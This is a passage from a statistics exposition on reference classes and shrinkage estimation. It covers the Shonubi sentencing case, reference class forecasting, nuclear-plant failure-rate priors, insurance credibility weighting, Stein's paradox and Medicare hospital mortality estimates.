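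Weinstein also appointed two experts, David Schum and Peter Tillers. They objected that the simulation treated the seven loads as independent, although one person's loads are likely to resemble each other. A delivery firm makes the same mistake if it treats repeated jobs by one robot as jobs by different robots. If the simulation had instead picked one smuggler's load and used it for all seven trips, the total would have passed 2,090 grams in only about 82% of the runs. Running the simulation 100,000 times could not correct this, because the extra runs added no information to the 117 records.

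Schum tried filling 103 balloons with a pound of powdered sugar and thought about what it would be like to swallow them. He concluded that smugglers probably improve with practice. He then made two estimates in which Shonubi's loads rose from the smallest carried by any of the 117 smugglers to the 427.4 grams of his last trip. Weinstein made another estimate. He assigned each trip a probability that Shonubi had carried heroin on it and multiplied this by a deliberately low guess at the load.

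| Basis of the estimate | Total for the eight trips, in grams |
|---|---|
| Last load multiplied by eight | 3,419 |
| Boyum's 99% lower limit, plus the last load | 2,518 |
| Weinstein's probabilities and low guesses | 2,110 |
| Loads rising by equal steps | 1,930 |
| Loads rising more slowly | 1,479 |
| Only the load that the chemist measured | 427 |

The estimates vary widely, but the sentence depended only on which range the total fell into. The total would reach 1,000 grams if Shonubi had carried 573 grams on the seven earlier trips, or about 82 grams per trip. Only one of the 117 smugglers had carried less than 100 grams. Schum and Tillers agreed with the defence that statistics about other people could not prove the quantity on their own, but thought that the statistics and the other evidence together supported a total of at least 1,000 grams. Weinstein found that the total was between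 1,000 and 3,000 grams, added the increase the appeals court had required for Shonubi's lies in court, and again sentenced him to 151 months in prison.

The appeals court threw out the sentence a second time. Newman (1997), in *United States v. Shonubi*, wrote for the court that records of what 117 other people had carried were not specific evidence of what Shonubi had carried. Weinstein had pointed out that everyone accepted an estimate for 103 balloons based on only four. Newman replied that the defence had never objected to that estimate, and that it concerned the crime for which the jury had convicted Shonubi. The balloons were also Shonubi's own. In a footnote, Newman added Finkelstein's statistical point that the chemist chose the four balloons at random, whereas the 117 smugglers were those who got caught. In May 1997 Weinstein complied and reduced the sentence, according to Punch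 and Jurists' *U.S. v. Shonubi* (1997).

Colyvan, Regan and Ferson (2001), in *Is it a crime to belong to a reference class*, side with Newman. They stress that the right class is hard to establish and that statistics about a class are only weakly connected to what the defendant himself chose to do. The second objection belongs to a wider debate about statistical proof in court.

Shonubi's job illustrates the first objection. He was a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and the average toll collector presumably smuggles no heroin. A court can reject this class because it already knows that Shonubi was a smuggler. It is harder to choose among all smugglers at the airport, Nigerian smugglers, male smugglers of his age and smugglers on their third trip. Cheng's method could compare some of these classes, because the customs records included age and sex. But Finkelstein noted that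 the records did not include how many trips each smuggler had made, so no criterion could test whether loads grew with experience, which was the main point in dispute.

However, the difficulty of choosing a class casts more doubt on an exact total than on the conclusion that the total exceeded 1,000 grams. Even Schum's lowest estimate was well above that.

People may also demand specific evidence for reasons other than accuracy. *The specific evidence rule* argues that a reference class has to be general, so narrowing one until it has only one member is inconsistent. On this view, a legal system that refuses to judge people by their class is making a political choice based on values such as personal autonomy.

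### Whether people predict better from a class

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky were more worried about people who ignore classes. In the late 1970s they argued that people planning a project tend to take an **inside view**. They think through the details of their own plan and pay too little attention to how similar projects turned out, so they underestimate costs, delays and risks. Kahneman and Tversky recommended also using the results of similar projects, which became known as taking the **outside view**.

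**Reference class forecasting** turns this advice into a procedure. The forecaster finds a class of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their results, and compares the new project with it. She still has to choose the class. Someone estimating how long a psychology textbook will take to write could look at all books, all textbooks or only psychology textbooks. Forecasters sometimes call arguments about which class to use "reference class tennis".

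The best experimental evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored over four years. Welton Chang, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned some of the volunteers to a training course that took less than an hour, and compared their forecasts of world events with those of untrained volunteers. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and what happens (1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't). The trained forecasters' scores were 6% to 11% better, a useful gain from such a short course. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the trained group was more able to begin with. But looking for comparison classes was only one of several techniques the course taught, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from it.

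Governments have used reference class forecasting mainly for large construction projects. Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher on such projects, and the consulting firm COWI developed a version that the UK Department for Transport adopted as guidance in 2004. That October, the engineering firm Ove Arup and Partners Scotland used it to review plans for a tram line in Edinburgh. The planners expected the line to cost £320 million, including £64 million for overruns. The reviewers used data on past projects to estimate a median cost of £357 million and an 80% chance that the cost would stay below £400 million.

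The tram line that opened in 2014, on a somewhat different route, cost £776 million, or about £628 million in 2004 prices. Using the class average had raised the forecast, but not nearly enough. One overrun cannot refute an 80% forecast, but the reviewers had already warned that their figures were probably too low, because the guidance's allowances were for projects that had reached the decision to build. The Edinburgh project was still at an earlier and riskier stage.

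## Estimating a class's risk from records: failure data for nuclear plants

After choosing a class, an analyst has to estimate its average risk and its spread from records. Nuclear engineers have written rules for doing this. The accidents they worry about most are too rare for them to estimate the risk by counting past cases, so they estimate the chance of reactor core damage from the chances of smaller failures that could lead to it, such as a pump stopping or a diesel generator not starting. They call this **probabilistic risk assessment**. A single plant may have had very few failures of a given kind, or none, so analysts start with **generic data**, the records of similar equipment at many plants, and add **plant-specific data** where they have them.

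Eide, Wierman and colleagues (2007) compiled the standard generic estimates for US plants in *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events*, known by its report number, NUREG/CR-6928. Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt (2021) published the third update under the same title, using mostly data from 2006 to 2020. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the results in its risk models of every US commercial plant.

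### From failure reports to a distribution

Analysts first define the type of component and the ways it can fail. "Pump" is too broad a category, because some pumps are driven by electric motors and others by steam turbines, and some run all the time while others stand by for an emergency. Failing to start and failing to keep running are separate **failure modes**. Analysts measure failures to start per attempted start and failures to keep running per hour of running. They then collect the number of failures and the exposure (starts or hours) for each plant separately.

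Suppose that ten plants have each run pumps of one type for a total of a million hours, and they had 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 4, 4 and 6 failures. That makes 20 failures in 10 million hours, or 2 per million. Some of the differences between plants are due to chance. If every plant had the same constant rate, the counts would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so their variance should be about 2. Their sample variance is 4, and the excess of 2 is an estimate of how much the plants' own rates vary.

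Analysts usually describe these rates with a gamma distribution, which has a shape parameter α and a second parameter β, measured in hours. Its mean is α/β and its variance is α/β². If the rates, measured in failures per million hours, have a mean of 2 and a variance of 2, then α = 2 and β = 1,000,000 hours. About 90% of plants should then have rates between 0.36 and 4.7 per million hours.

This calculation is the simplest way to fit the distribution. Ma and colleagues first try **empirical Bayes**, a search for the α and β that make the whole set of plant records most probable. They refer readers to an NRC handbook, NUREG/CR-6823, for this and other estimation methods.

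### Updating the estimate for one plant

An eleventh plant has had one failure in 200,000 hours, a raw rate of 5 per million. Write λ for its own rate, x for its failures and T for its hours. The gamma distribution fitted to the other ten plants is the prior:

λ ~ Gamma(α, β), with density proportional to λ^(α − 1) e^(−βλ).

The probability of x failures in T hours is Poisson, and proportional to λ^x e^(−λT). Bayes' rule multiplies the two, and the product has the same form as the prior:

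λ | x ~ Gamma(α + x, β + T), with mean (α + x) / (β + T).

The prior therefore has the same effect as having already seen α failures in β hours at this plant. For the eleventh plant, the posterior mean is

(2 + 1) / (1,000,000 + 200,000) = 2.5 failures per million hours.

The plant supplied a sixth of the hours in the denominator, so its record has a credibility weight of one sixth, which means it moves the estimate a sixth of the way from 2 to 5.

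| Plant's own record | Raw rate per million hours | Posterior mean | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.0 | 0.36 to 4.7 |
| 0 failures in 200,000 hours | 0 | 1.7 | 0.30 to 4.0 |
| 1 failure in 200,000 hours | 5 | 2.5 | 0.68 to 5.2 |
| 5 failures in 1 million hours | 5 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 5.9 |
| 50 failures in 10 million hours | 5 | 4.7 | 3.7 to 5.9 |

One failure in a short record makes the interval slightly wider than it was with no record, because the failure makes high rates more plausible without ruling out low ones.

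For failures to start, analysts use a beta distribution instead of a gamma. After x failures in n starts, the posterior mean is (α + x) / (α + β + n).

The formula gives an estimate even when the plant clearly doesn't belong with the others. With the same prior, a plant has only about a 0.07% chance of five or more failures in 200,000 hours. If it had five, the formula would give 5.8 failures per million hours, but the analyst ought to find out what is different about the plant before using this number. According to *Appendix B Generic Failure Data*, a compilation based on the nuclear estimates, Ma and colleagues advise checking that the prior and the plant's data are consistent.

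### A precise average can be a poor prior

The most serious mistake in this procedure is to divide all the failures by all the hours and treat the result as each plant's failure rate. The 650 normally running motor-driven pumps in the 2020 update had 129 failures in 56.75 million hours, or 2.3 per million hours. With so many failures, the average is quite precise, with a 90% interval from about 2.0 to 2.6. But the distribution that Ma and colleagues fitted across plants runs from 0.39 to 5.4.

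Suppose a plant has five failures in 200,000 hours with pumps of this type, a raw rate of 25 per million hours. If the analyst uses the narrow interval as her prior, she gives it the weight of almost 57 million hours of experience at this plant, and the five failures raise her estimate only to 2.4 per million hours. If she uses the fitted distribution (α = 1.97, β = 872,000 hours), they raise it to 6.5. A single pump would have to run for about 6,500 years before its own record carried as much weight as the first prior, and for about 100 years to match the second.

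The number of failures doesn't show how much plants differ, as the following examples from the 2020 update make clear.

| Component and failure mode | Failures | Exposure | Mean | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generator fails to start | 136 | 61,363 starts | 0.22% | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| Turbine-driven pump fails to start | 105 | 22,512 starts | 0.53% | 0.05% to 1.5% |
| Running motor-driven pump stops | 129 | 56.75 million hours | 2.3 per million hours | 0.39 to 5.4 |
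| Standby motor-driven pump stops after the first hour | 92 | 19.2 million hours | 8.1 per million hours | 0.04 to 31 |

When data on a particular diesel generator are missing, the generic average is a good substitute because most plants seem to be close to it. The average is much less informative for a turbine-driven pump, since the 95th percentile is about 32 times the 5th.

In the last row, dividing failures by hours gives a pooled rate of 4.8 per million, but the mean of the fitted distribution is 8.1. The pooled rate gives more weight to plants with more running hours, and those plants evidently had lower failure rates.

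### Kaplan's two stages

The prior for the eleventh plant came from only ten others. That plant's failure rate is uncertain because plants differ, and the analyst is also unsure how much they differ.

Kaplan (1983), in *On a Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Determining Failure Rates from Experiential Data*, proposed using Bayes' theorem twice. In the first stage, the analyst considers many possible distributions of rates across plants and uses the generic records to work out how probable each one is. Their weighted average becomes the prior for the particular plant, and in the second stage she updates it with that plant's record. With gamma distributions, the calculation is

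p(λ | x, generic records) ∝ P(x | λ) ∫∫ p(λ | α, β) p(α, β | generic records) dα dβ.

Here p(λ | α, β) describes the spread between plants, and p(α, β | generic records) describes what the analyst still doesn't know about that spread.

For example, suppose the analyst considers only two distributions possible and initially thinks them equally likely. In distribution A, every plant has a rate of exactly 2 per million hours. In distribution B, the rates follow the gamma distribution with α = 2 and β = 1,000,000 hours.

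1. The records of the ten plants are about 2.9 times as probable under B as under A. This raises the probability of B from 50% to 75%.
2. The eleventh plant's single failure in 200,000 hours is slightly more probable under A, so the probability of B falls to 72%. Her estimate is 2 per million under A and 2.5 under B, and the weighted average is about 2.4.

Although the ten plants' failures ranged from zero to six, there is still a one-in-four chance that the plants don't differ at all (A). A hundred plants with the same pattern of failures would make B tens of thousands of times as probable as A. The estimate for the eleventh plant would then be 2.5, but its own rate would still be very uncertain.

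Empirical Bayes is quicker because it uses only the best-fitting α and β, but this leaves out the uncertainty about them. Ma and colleagues allow for that uncertainty with a correction named after the statisticians Robert Kass and Duane Steffey. If the plant being judged is also one of those used to fit the prior, empirical Bayes counts its record twice. The full two-stage method requires the analyst to have an initial opinion about α and β, and some very vague opinions don't give a valid probability distribution even after she includes the data.

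### When the rules require plant data

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society publish a joint standard for these assessments. The *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) is a recent edition, but the current NRC guidance (Regulatory Guide 1.200, Revision 3) endorses the 2009 edition with some exceptions, according to NukeWorker, a website for the nuclear workforce.

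The 2009 edition grades the parts of an assessment by "capability category". In Category I, generic estimates are enough for most equipment, but the analyst should use plant-specific estimates, if she has them, for unusual features of the plant's design or operation. In Category II, she must use Bayesian updating or an equivalent method to combine generic and plant-specific evidence for every failure that contributes significantly to the plant's risk, unless the plant's own data are sufficient. If she has neither generic nor plant-specific data, she can use data on the most similar equipment for which they exist, adjusted for the differences, or rely on expert judgment and record her reasons.

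EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, quotes the NRC's view that Category II is detailed enough for most applications. A plant can therefore use the generic average for equipment that hardly affects its risk, but for important equipment the average is only a starting point once the plant has its own records.

### When the records don't reveal the spread

Sometimes there are too few failures to estimate how much plants differ, as when no plant has had any. If empirical Bayes gives no result, or a distribution so wide that its 5th percentile is more than 10,000 times smaller than its mean, Ma and colleagues pool all the plants and use the Jeffreys prior, which in effect adds half a failure to the count. Check valves, for example, had no failures to open in 44,791 attempts, so their estimated risk is 0.5/44,792, or about 0.001%.

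Adding half a failure to the count reasonably avoids an estimate of zero, but the width of the resulting distribution reflects only uncertainty about the average. The 2020 update lists 1,755 air-operated valves, with a total of 50 failures to open and 27 failures to close in 165,942 demands. For failure to close, the fitted distribution runs from 0.0002% to 0.066%. For failure to open, the analysts used the pooled records, and the interval runs from 0.024% to 0.038%. The plants may really be more alike in how often their valves fail to open. However, with about a hundred reactors and only 50 failures, fairly large differences could easily have gone unnoticed.

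The first edition used a wide distribution in such cases, partly so that a plant could update it with its own data. The compilers dropped it before the 2020 update because the estimates are mainly used in the NRC's risk models, where the wide distributions produced too much uncertainty about core damage. The change affects anyone who uses the table as a prior. If a plant's air-operated valves fail to open twice in 1,000 demands, an estimate that starts from the pooled distribution rises only from 0.030% to 0.031%. It rises to 0.095% if it starts from a wide distribution with the same mean and a shape of ½.

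The table gives no failure counts for some failure modes, such as ruptures of valves and pumps. Instead, its mean rates for ruptures that leak to the outside are 7% of the rates for small external leaks. An engineer who uses one of these rates is relying on that ratio as well as on the generic records.

### Errors in the records

Statistical methods can't correct a badly defined class. In *Component Reliability Data Issues for Continued Discussion with NRC*, written for a group of companies that own pressurized water reactors, Kiper, Trull and Degonish (2020) criticised the previous set of estimates, which used data up to 2015. One example was the standby motor-driven pumps, which had run for about 41 hours per start, far too long for equipment that mostly does short tests. Some pumps in the class only stand by for emergencies, while others also run during normal operation, so Kiper and colleagues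 suggested separating the two kinds.

The NRC accepted some of the industry's criticisms, but the 2020 update still puts 1,311 of these pumps in one group, with about 47 running hours per start. Grouping them together may partly explain why their estimated failure rates vary so much, from 0.04 to 31 per million hours. Some of the apparent variation between plants could come from differences between kinds of pump.

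The definition of a failure mode can matter just as much. In one test, workers noticed oil leaking from a diesel generator about ten minutes after it started, and the leak was recorded as a failure in the first hour. Kiper and colleagues thought the leaking pipe had probably cracked from fatigue built up over many earlier runs. If so, the leak could have appeared at any point in a long run, so it provides little information about the first hour in particular.

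They therefore proposed combining first-hour and later failures for much of the standby equipment. The turbine-driven pumps that supply emergency water to steam generators had 40 failures in 12,076 first hours and 13 in 9,283 later hours. With separate rates for the two periods, such a pump has about a 3.5% chance of stopping during a 24-hour run. With one combined rate, the same data give a 5.8% chance.

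Other problems are simpler. For standby chillers, the 2015 data listed 61 failures in 279,348 hours for the first hour of running, and the same numbers for all later hours. The data also contained 132 cases of air-operated valves moving when they shouldn't have, while another Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) database had 67. Part of the trouble is that someone has to interpret each report. The NRC has pointed out that plants use their own terminology and that it isn't always clear whether an event was "truly" a failure.

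Under-reporting would make the estimates too low. If every plant reported only 80% of its failures, all the rates would be 20% too low, and collecting more reports of the same quality wouldn't help. If some plants reported more fully than others, they would look less reliable by comparison, and the estimated spread among plants would be wrong too. Ma and colleagues say that staff at Idaho National Laboratory review the failure reports and remove or correct suspicious counts of starts and hours. This should catch many mistakes in the reports, but unreported failures are harder to find.

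### Comparing the estimates with later records

Old records can also mislead because plants' performance changes. Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* describes a general improvement at US plants since the 1980s and early 1990s. The first edition of the generic estimates mostly used data from 1998 to 2002. Ma and colleagues use the most recent 15 years where they can, but they need longer periods for many rare events, and some of their estimates for reactor protection equipment still rely on data from the late 1980s and early 1990s.

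Comparing successive editions gives a rough idea of how well the estimates hold up. The table below shows how many failures the rates in the 2015 data, as Kiper and colleagues list them, would predict for the starts and hours in the 2020 update.

| Failure mode | Predicted from the 2015 data | Recorded, 2006–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Standby motor-driven pump fails to start | 299 | 227 |
| Turbine-driven pump fails to start | 124 | 105 |
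| Diesel generator fails to start | 174 | 136 |
| Diesel generator stops after the first hour | 189 | 155 |
| Turbine-driven pump stops after the first hour | 9 | 17 |
| Combustion turbine generator fails to start | 15 | 21 |

For the four most common failures, the older rates were 18% to 32% too high. This fits the general improvement, and a plant that used the older averages would have erred on the safe side. In the last two rows, the older rates were too low. There were only three combustion turbine generators, so their record could easily change by chance. For turbine-driven pumps, the number of later running hours fell from 11,205 to 4,454 between editions, much more than the number of starts did, which suggests that the method of counting hours had changed.

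The comparison is not an independent test, because both editions include data from 2006 to 2015. It also covers only the industry average. Testing the method on individual plants would require estimating each plant's rate from the generic prior and its early record, then comparing that estimate with the plant's later failures.

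## Combining the class average with a system's own record

The eleventh nuclear plant had one failure in 200,000 hours, which moved the analyst's estimate a sixth of the way from the other plants' average to the plant's own rate. American insurers were combining class averages with individual records in a similar way in the 1910s, decades before anyone had a general proof that the method was sound.

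### The credibility formula

The problem came up in insurance against accidents at work. Whitney, in *The Theory of Experience Rating*, explained in 1918 why it hardly arose elsewhere. A life insurance customer dies only once, and fires are too rare for one building's record to mean much. But a machine shop has enough accidents for its own record to be useful. An insurer who knows only that a business is a machine shop should charge it the average rate for machine shops. If the shop is large, its own record may be a better guide. Usually the two disagree, and the insurer has to decide how much weight each deserves:

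estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × class average.

Z is the credibility weight, a number from 0 to 1. To find the best value, suppose that own rates in the class have mean μ and variance τ². A member with own rate θ has a record of n uses, and the share of them that failed is r. The estimate Zr + (1 − Z)μ can be wrong for two reasons: r differs from θ by chance, and μ differs from θ because members of the class differ. The chance error averages out to zero whatever θ is, so the two errors are uncorrelated and

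expected squared error = Z² × v/n + (1 − Z)² × τ².

Here v is the variance of the result of a single use when the own rate is fixed, averaged over the class. Setting the derivative with respect to Z to zero gives

Z = n / (n + k), where k = v / τ².

k is the variance within a member's record divided by the variance between members, and it equals the length of record at which the class average and the member's own record deserve equal weight. If members hardly differ, k is large and the insurer should mostly ignore a shop's own record, because any difference from the average is probably luck. Even a short record deserves substantial weight when members differ a lot, because k is then small.

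For example, suppose that the failure rates of a class of machines follow a beta distribution with α = 2 and β = 98. The class average is 2%, the variance between machines is 0.000194 and the average variance within a record is 0.0194, so k is 100. (With a beta distribution, k always equals α + β.) A machine that has passed 50 trials without a failure has Z = 50/150 = 1/3, and its estimated risk is

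1/3 × 0% + 2/3 × 2% = 1.33%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer, (2 + 0)/(100 + 50). The estimate would be 1% after 100 clean trials and 0.2% after 900.

Whitney derived a similar weight by assuming that members' own rates follow a normal distribution. He also allowed for uncertainty in the class average, which adds to τ² in the formula, so the member's own record gets more weight when the average is poorly known.

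The formula became standard in the United States and worked well, but actuaries kept looking for a more general justification. At a conference in Lucerne, Buhlmann (1965) gave the least-squares argument above in *Experience Rating and Credibility*. He pointed out that it doesn't depend on the shape of either distribution, so an insurer needs only the two variances. Buhlmann also thought that minimizing squared error was not a sufficient reason for using the posterior mean, and he added that customers with the same record should, as a group, pay premiums that cover their own losses. Only the posterior mean achieves this for every possible record, which makes it calibrated among members with the same record as well as over the whole class.

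The credibility formula gives the best estimate that is a linear function of the record. For beta and gamma priors, this estimate is exactly the posterior mean, but for other priors the two can differ considerably. For the delivery fleet, in which 90% of the robots fail on 0.1% of jobs and the other 10% fail on 5%, k is about 26.

| Record of one robot | Credibility formula | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
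| None | 0.59% | 0.59% |
| One job, failed | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 100 jobs, all clean | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| 101 jobs, one failure | 0.91% | 0.27% |

In the last row the formula gives an estimate more than three times too high. It takes into account how much the robots vary but not that there are only two kinds. A bad robot would probably have failed about five times in 101 jobs, so this one is almost certainly good and had some bad luck.

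American actuaries also used a cruder rule, which gives a record full weight once it reaches a certain size. A smaller record gets a weight equal to the square root of its size divided by the size needed for full weight. In an example from the textbook chapter *Credibility and Bonus-Malus*, a record gets full weight when it has a 90% chance of being within 5% of the true mean. With a failure rate of 2%, this takes about 53,000 trials, so 50 trials would get a weight of only 3%, compared with 33% under the formula. The rule accounts for how noisy the record is but not for how much the members of the class differ, although the weight should depend on both.

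### Stein's paradox

The credibility formula assumes that the members come from a population with a known mean and variance. In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein showed that shrinkage can reduce error without this assumption. He considered several unknown quantities, each measured once with a normally distributed error of the same known size. He proved that with three or more quantities, a shrinkage method has a smaller expected total squared error than using each measurement as the estimate of its quantity, whatever the true values are. He and Willard James published a simple version of the method in 1961.

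When the estimates shrink towards the average of the measurements, the method needs at least four quantities. Write y for one of J measurements, ȳ for their average and σ² for the variance of the measurement error. Then

estimate = ȳ + c(y − ȳ), where c = 1 − (J − 3)σ² / Σ(y − ȳ)².

The factor c does the same job as Z. If the measurements vary hardly more than chance alone would make them, the sum in the denominator is small, c is close to zero and every estimate moves almost all the way to the average. If they vary far more than chance, c is close to 1 and they hardly move. (When c comes out negative, statisticians set it to zero.)

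In *Stein's Paradox in Statistics* (1977), Bradley Efron and Carl Morris tested the method on baseball players. They used 18 players' first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict each player's batting average, the share of at-bats that produce a hit, for the rest of the season. The 18 players averaged .265 in those early at-bats. The formula gave c = 0.212, so it moved each player's estimate almost four fifths of the way from his own early average to the group's.

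| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunken estimate | Rest of the season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberto Clemente | .400 | .294 | .346 |
| Jay Johnstone | .333 | .280 | .222 |
| Ellie Rodriguez | .222 | .256 | .226 |
| Thurman Munson | .178 | .247 | .316 |

Shrinking the raw averages reduced the total squared error over all 18 players by about 70%, from 0.077 to 0.022. The shrunken estimate was closer than the raw average for 16 of the players. Rodriguez was one of the two exceptions, because his early average happened to be almost exactly right.

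Efron and Morris included Clemente, already famous as an exceptional hitter, because they expected the method to do worst with somebody like him. The shrinkage estimate was 52 points too low, while his raw average was 54 points too high. A baseball fan could have made a better estimate than either by remembering his earlier seasons.

### Who does worse under shrinkage

Stein's result concerns the total error, so shrinkage can make the estimate for an unusual member worse while improving the estimates for others. In the class of machines with an average failure rate of 2%, the typical (root-mean-square) error after 50 trials is 2.0 percentage points for the raw records and 1.1 for the shrunken estimates. A machine in this class with a true failure rate of 10% will fail 5 times in 50 trials on average. With 5 failures, its shrunken estimate is (2 + 5)/150, or 4.7%, which is less than half its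 true rate. The typical error for this machine is 5.5 percentage points with shrinkage and 4.2 without.

Shrinkage gives a larger expected squared error than the machine's own record alone for any machine in this class whose true rate is above about 7.2% (roughly the worst 0.6% of machines) or below about 0.54% (roughly the best 10%). Estimates for the best machines are still within a percentage point or two of the truth. The errors for the worst machines are larger and more dangerous, because shrinkage tends to underestimate their risk.

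Fifty trials are too few to identify the unusual machines reliably, so simply exempting them doesn't avoid this problem. Most machines with four failures in 50 trials are ordinary ones that had bad luck. Efron and Morris suggested letting no estimate move more than a fixed distance from the raw record. This gives up a little of the overall gain but limits how bad the estimate for any one member of the class can be.

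If the unusual members share a visible feature, however, the error comes from the average towards which the estimates shrink, and choosing a better average can correct it.

### Medicare's small hospitals

Shrinkage can greatly change published death rates. *Cross-classified Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy (MAIHDA)* covers 43,247 patients who went to one of 68 Swedish hospitals after a first heart attack. The share who died within 30 days ranged across hospitals from 3.45% to 17.32% before shrinkage and from 6.27% to 12.21% after it.

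Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, faced a harder version of this problem on its Hospital Compare website. Some American hospitals treat only a few heart attacks a year. Harlan Krumholz, a cardiologist at Yale, and his colleagues had proposed a model in which the chance that patient j dies at hospital h is

log-odds of death = α_h + (effect of the patient's age, illnesses and so on).

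The hospital effects α_h come from one normal distribution for the whole country. If a hospital has few patients, its α_h shrinks almost completely to the national mean. To calculate a hospital's published rate, the website divided the deaths the model predicted for its patients by the number expected if a typical hospital had treated them, and multiplied the result by the national death rate of about 15%. A tiny hospital's published rate would therefore be close to 15% almost regardless of how many of its patients died.

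This would be reasonable if small hospitals were no different from the rest. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) tested whether they were in *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship*, using Medicare claims for 208,157 heart attack patients at 3,629 hospitals. They sorted the hospitals by size into five groups, each with enough patients that chance had little effect on its death rate. They then adjusted each group's death rate for how ill the patients were and compared it with the model's estimates. They concluded that the model understated how much worse the small hospitals typically did, and recommended adding the number of patients, or "volume", to the model.

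The model's designers knew that volume mattered. Krumholz also co-wrote *Hospital Volume and 30-Day Mortality for Three Common Medical Conditions* (Ross, Normand and colleagues, 2010), which found lower death rates at busier hospitals for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. For surgery, Dimick (2009) had already built a measure that combined each hospital's own death rate with the mortality predicted from its volume.

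George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, later worked out the alternative for Hospital Compare in detail. They replaced the single national mean with one that depends on volume. In the simplest version it is

mean of α_h = γ₀ + γ₁ × log(volume + 1).

If volume didn't matter, the estimate of γ₁ would be near zero and the model would reduce to the old one. The estimate was −0.106, with a 95% interval from −0.116 to −0.096, so a hospital with ten times as many patients would have odds of death about 22% lower for the same patient. The estimate for a hospital with a short record still shrinks towards an average, but now towards the average for hospitals of about the same size.

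George and colleagues fitted the models to two years of data and tested them on the next six months. The test compared 1,302 patients at the smallest fifth of hospitals with 6,510 patients at the largest fifth. Patients at the small hospitals were older, with an average age of 84 compared with 78 at the large ones, and more often had other illnesses, so they matched each small-hospital patient with five similar patients at large hospitals.

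| | Deaths at the smallest hospitals | Deaths among matched patients at the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 28.3% | 19.8% |
| Predicted, one national mean | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Predicted, mean depends on volume | 28.4% | 20.7% |
| Predicted, volume, staffing and facilities | 29.6% | 21.0% |

The national model predicted a gap of 1.5 percentage points when the actual gap was 8.5. The simple volume model came closest, although the most complicated model was better at predicting deaths across all hospitals. These results don't prove that small hospitals cause the extra deaths, since the patients may have differed in ways that Medicare's records don't include. But the hospitals' published rates were inaccurate predictions, and patients were using them to choose a hospital.

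In 2012 a committee of statisticians led by Arlene Ash reviewed the method for the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. The committee supported shrinkage and described the agency's task as comparing each hospital's mortality with the mortality expected from the national record for the same kinds of patients. CMS has generally refused to adjust for hospitals' own characteristics, arguing that this would hold some hospitals to a lower standard than others.

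That is a good reason for leaving volume out of the expected deaths, which set the standard. If small hospitals were expected to lose more patients, a bad small hospital would look acceptable. But the predicted deaths are supposed to show what will happen at this hospital, and leaving volume out makes them less accurate. Silber and colleagues had warned that the results would need to be reported carefully if the model included hospital characteristics.

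CMS has not adopted the change. Its heart attack model still uses a single national mean for hospital effects. *Evaluating Risk-Adjusted Hospital Performance Using Large-Scale Data on Mortality Rates of Patients* describes a model of the same form. Care Compare, the site that took over Hospital Compare's contents in 2020, doesn't rate hospitals with fewer than 25 cases in the reporting period, so the public doesn't see the least reliable estimates. Estimates for hospitals with somewhat more than 25 cases still shrink strongly towards the national average.

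Shrinking towards hospitals of similar size also has a drawback. Under the old model, Medicare would classify 30 of 4,396 hospitals as having high mortality. Under George and colleagues' fullest model, it would classify 1,028 that way, including 906 of the 1,116 with the fewest patients. Ten heart attack patients in three years are hardly enough to put a hospital in this category on its own results. George and colleagues accept that a good small hospital may be unable to overcome the poor record of its peers. They suggest publishing the uncertainty along with the estimate and looking for other characteristics that distinguish good small hospitals from bad ones.

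Volume isn't always a useful guide, either. In the English health service, *Do small hospitals have lower quality?* found that hospitals with more than 550 beds had heart attack death rates 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points below those of hospitals with fewer than 400 beds, against an average of 5.3%. It found no significant relationship between size and deaths from strokes or hip fractures. *Hospital procedure volume should not be used as a measure*, based on 261,412 American surgical patients, rejects volume as a measure of quality for four major operations. An analyst has to check the relationship for each condition before building it into the average.

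### Systems that have never failed

A system with no failures has a raw failure rate of zero, which is rarely believable. One can still calculate how high the rate could plausibly be. If the rate is p and the uses are independent, the chance of n clean uses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The upper 95% confidence limit for the failure rate after n clean uses is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the **rule of three**. After 3,000 clean uses, the limit is about 0.1%.

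Under the rule, a system with a failure rate above 0.1% would have had less than a 5% chance of such a good record. This doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.1%, because a probability for the rate itself requires a prior. The rule also ignores the class, so its limit can be much higher than an estimate that uses class data. For the delivery robot with 100 clean jobs, the rule gives a limit of 3%, while Bayes' rule and the fleet's records give an estimate of 0.10%.

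The following table shows the estimated risk of a system with 3,000 clean uses under different priors.

| Prior | Estimated risk per use |
|---|---|
| Every rate from 0 to 100% equally plausible | 0.033% |
| Jeffreys prior (adds half a failure) | 0.017% |
| Class of machines with average 2% and k = 100 | 0.065% |
| Fleet of good and bad robots | 0.10% |

The highest estimate is six times the lowest, although all four use the same long record. In the first three rows, the estimate is roughly α/n, where α is the number of failures that the prior in effect adds to the record (1, ½ and 2). More uses without a failure will lower all three estimates, but the ratios between them will stay about the same. In the last row, the estimate cannot go below 0.1%, because the firm believes that none of its robots has a lower risk.

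Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two researchers on software reliability in London, used this kind of reasoning in 1993 to show how little testing can prove about very safe systems. Suppose that software has run for T hours without failing, and that before the test the assessor considered every constant failure rate equally plausible. The probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is then

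T / (T + t).

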